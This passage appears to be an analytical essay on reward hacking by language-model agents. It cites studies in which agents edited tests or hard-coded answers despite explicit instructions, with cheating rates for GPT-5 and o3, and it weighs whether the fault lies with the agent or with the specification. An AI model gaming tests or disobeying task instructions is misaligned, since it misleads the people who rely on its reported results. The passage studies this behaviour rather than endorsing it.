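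The improvement can also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 that learned to write insecure code under an instruction to act as a malicious assistant. These models showed misalignment again under several other instructions, including harmless ones. Models trained with permission to hard-code test answers may not have this problem, because both the behavior and the instruction are different. But the finding is a reason to test them under many instructions before concluding that the habit hasn't spread.

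The experiments don't show that these models understand the difference between permitted and forbidden exploits. A model may just learn to hack when certain words appear in its instructions, and the sharp switch in *Countdown-Code* would look the same either way. Whether an exploit counts as specification gaming doesn't depend on the model's understanding, because permission changes what people intended regardless. Understanding matters more when deciding whether the exploit is a fault of the agent.

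### Whether the fault moves to the agent

One view is that an agent is at fault once it knows what people want and does something else to get the score. If a builder reads "do not paint over the damp" and paints over it, the owner blames the builder, not the wording of the contract. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* that edited the tests had read an instruction not to edit them, and the strict version of that instruction also told them what to do instead.

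The other view is that the fault still lies with the specification. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, describe reward hacking by a deployed agent as the same failure as reward hacking in training. The user's description of the task omits part of what they want, and the easiest plan that satisfies it literally is one they wouldn't have accepted. The paper attributes the failure to the difference between what people specified and what they meant. On this view, a language model that hard-codes answers is in the same position as the Brute, except that its specification is partly in English.

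This fits many cases, but not an agent that breaks an explicit instruction. A language-model agent often has two specifications, the written task and the tests. When it edits a test despite instructions not to, it satisfies the tests but violates the written task. It has gamed the tests, but unlike the Brute it has also disobeyed the person who set the task.

One way to tell which view fits a particular case is to keep the tests the same, state more clearly what is wanted, and see whether the agent still uses the exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this by planting a solution or a set of hidden tests where an agent might find them, and varying the instructions from a general request not to hack to an explicit ban on using those files. If a general request stops the agent, the exploit was at least partly due to the original instructions. If the agent opens the files despite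 the ban, unclear instructions can't be the reason.

By this standard, GPT-5's behaviour on the short problems in *ImpossibleBench* was mostly a problem with the instructions, since clearer wording reduced its cheating from 92% to 1%. On the repair jobs, GPT-5 still cheated 54% of the time with clearer wording, which suggests that the problem there was with the agent. METR also believes that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

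But part of that 54% came from how the researchers ran the experiment. The strict instructions told the agent to stop if it found a faulty test, while the surrounding software reported each failed attempt and required the agent to continue for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase that ended the task and referred it to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. An agent that cheats only when it has no effective way to stop is less clearly at fault than one that cheats even when it can stop. Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less when it was given the same option.

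Better tests don't always remove the problem either. Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, to bring the visible score closer to what users wanted. On the database task, this cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 percentage points to 9. On the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. If incomplete visible tests were the only cause of the gap, making them more complete should have helped on both tasks.

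Knowledge of intent therefore matters, but only to a limited extent. If the instructions were clear and the agent used the exploit despite having a workable alternative, the agent has a defect that a better description of the task won't fix. That doesn't excuse the people who trained the agent or chose to rely on its score. The defect may come from an earlier specification. In one comparison by Thaman, the exploit rate was 0.6% without additional reinforcement learning and 13.9% with it. If that training rewarded models for passing tests by any means, an agent that ignores a written instruction may be doing what it was previously rewarded for.
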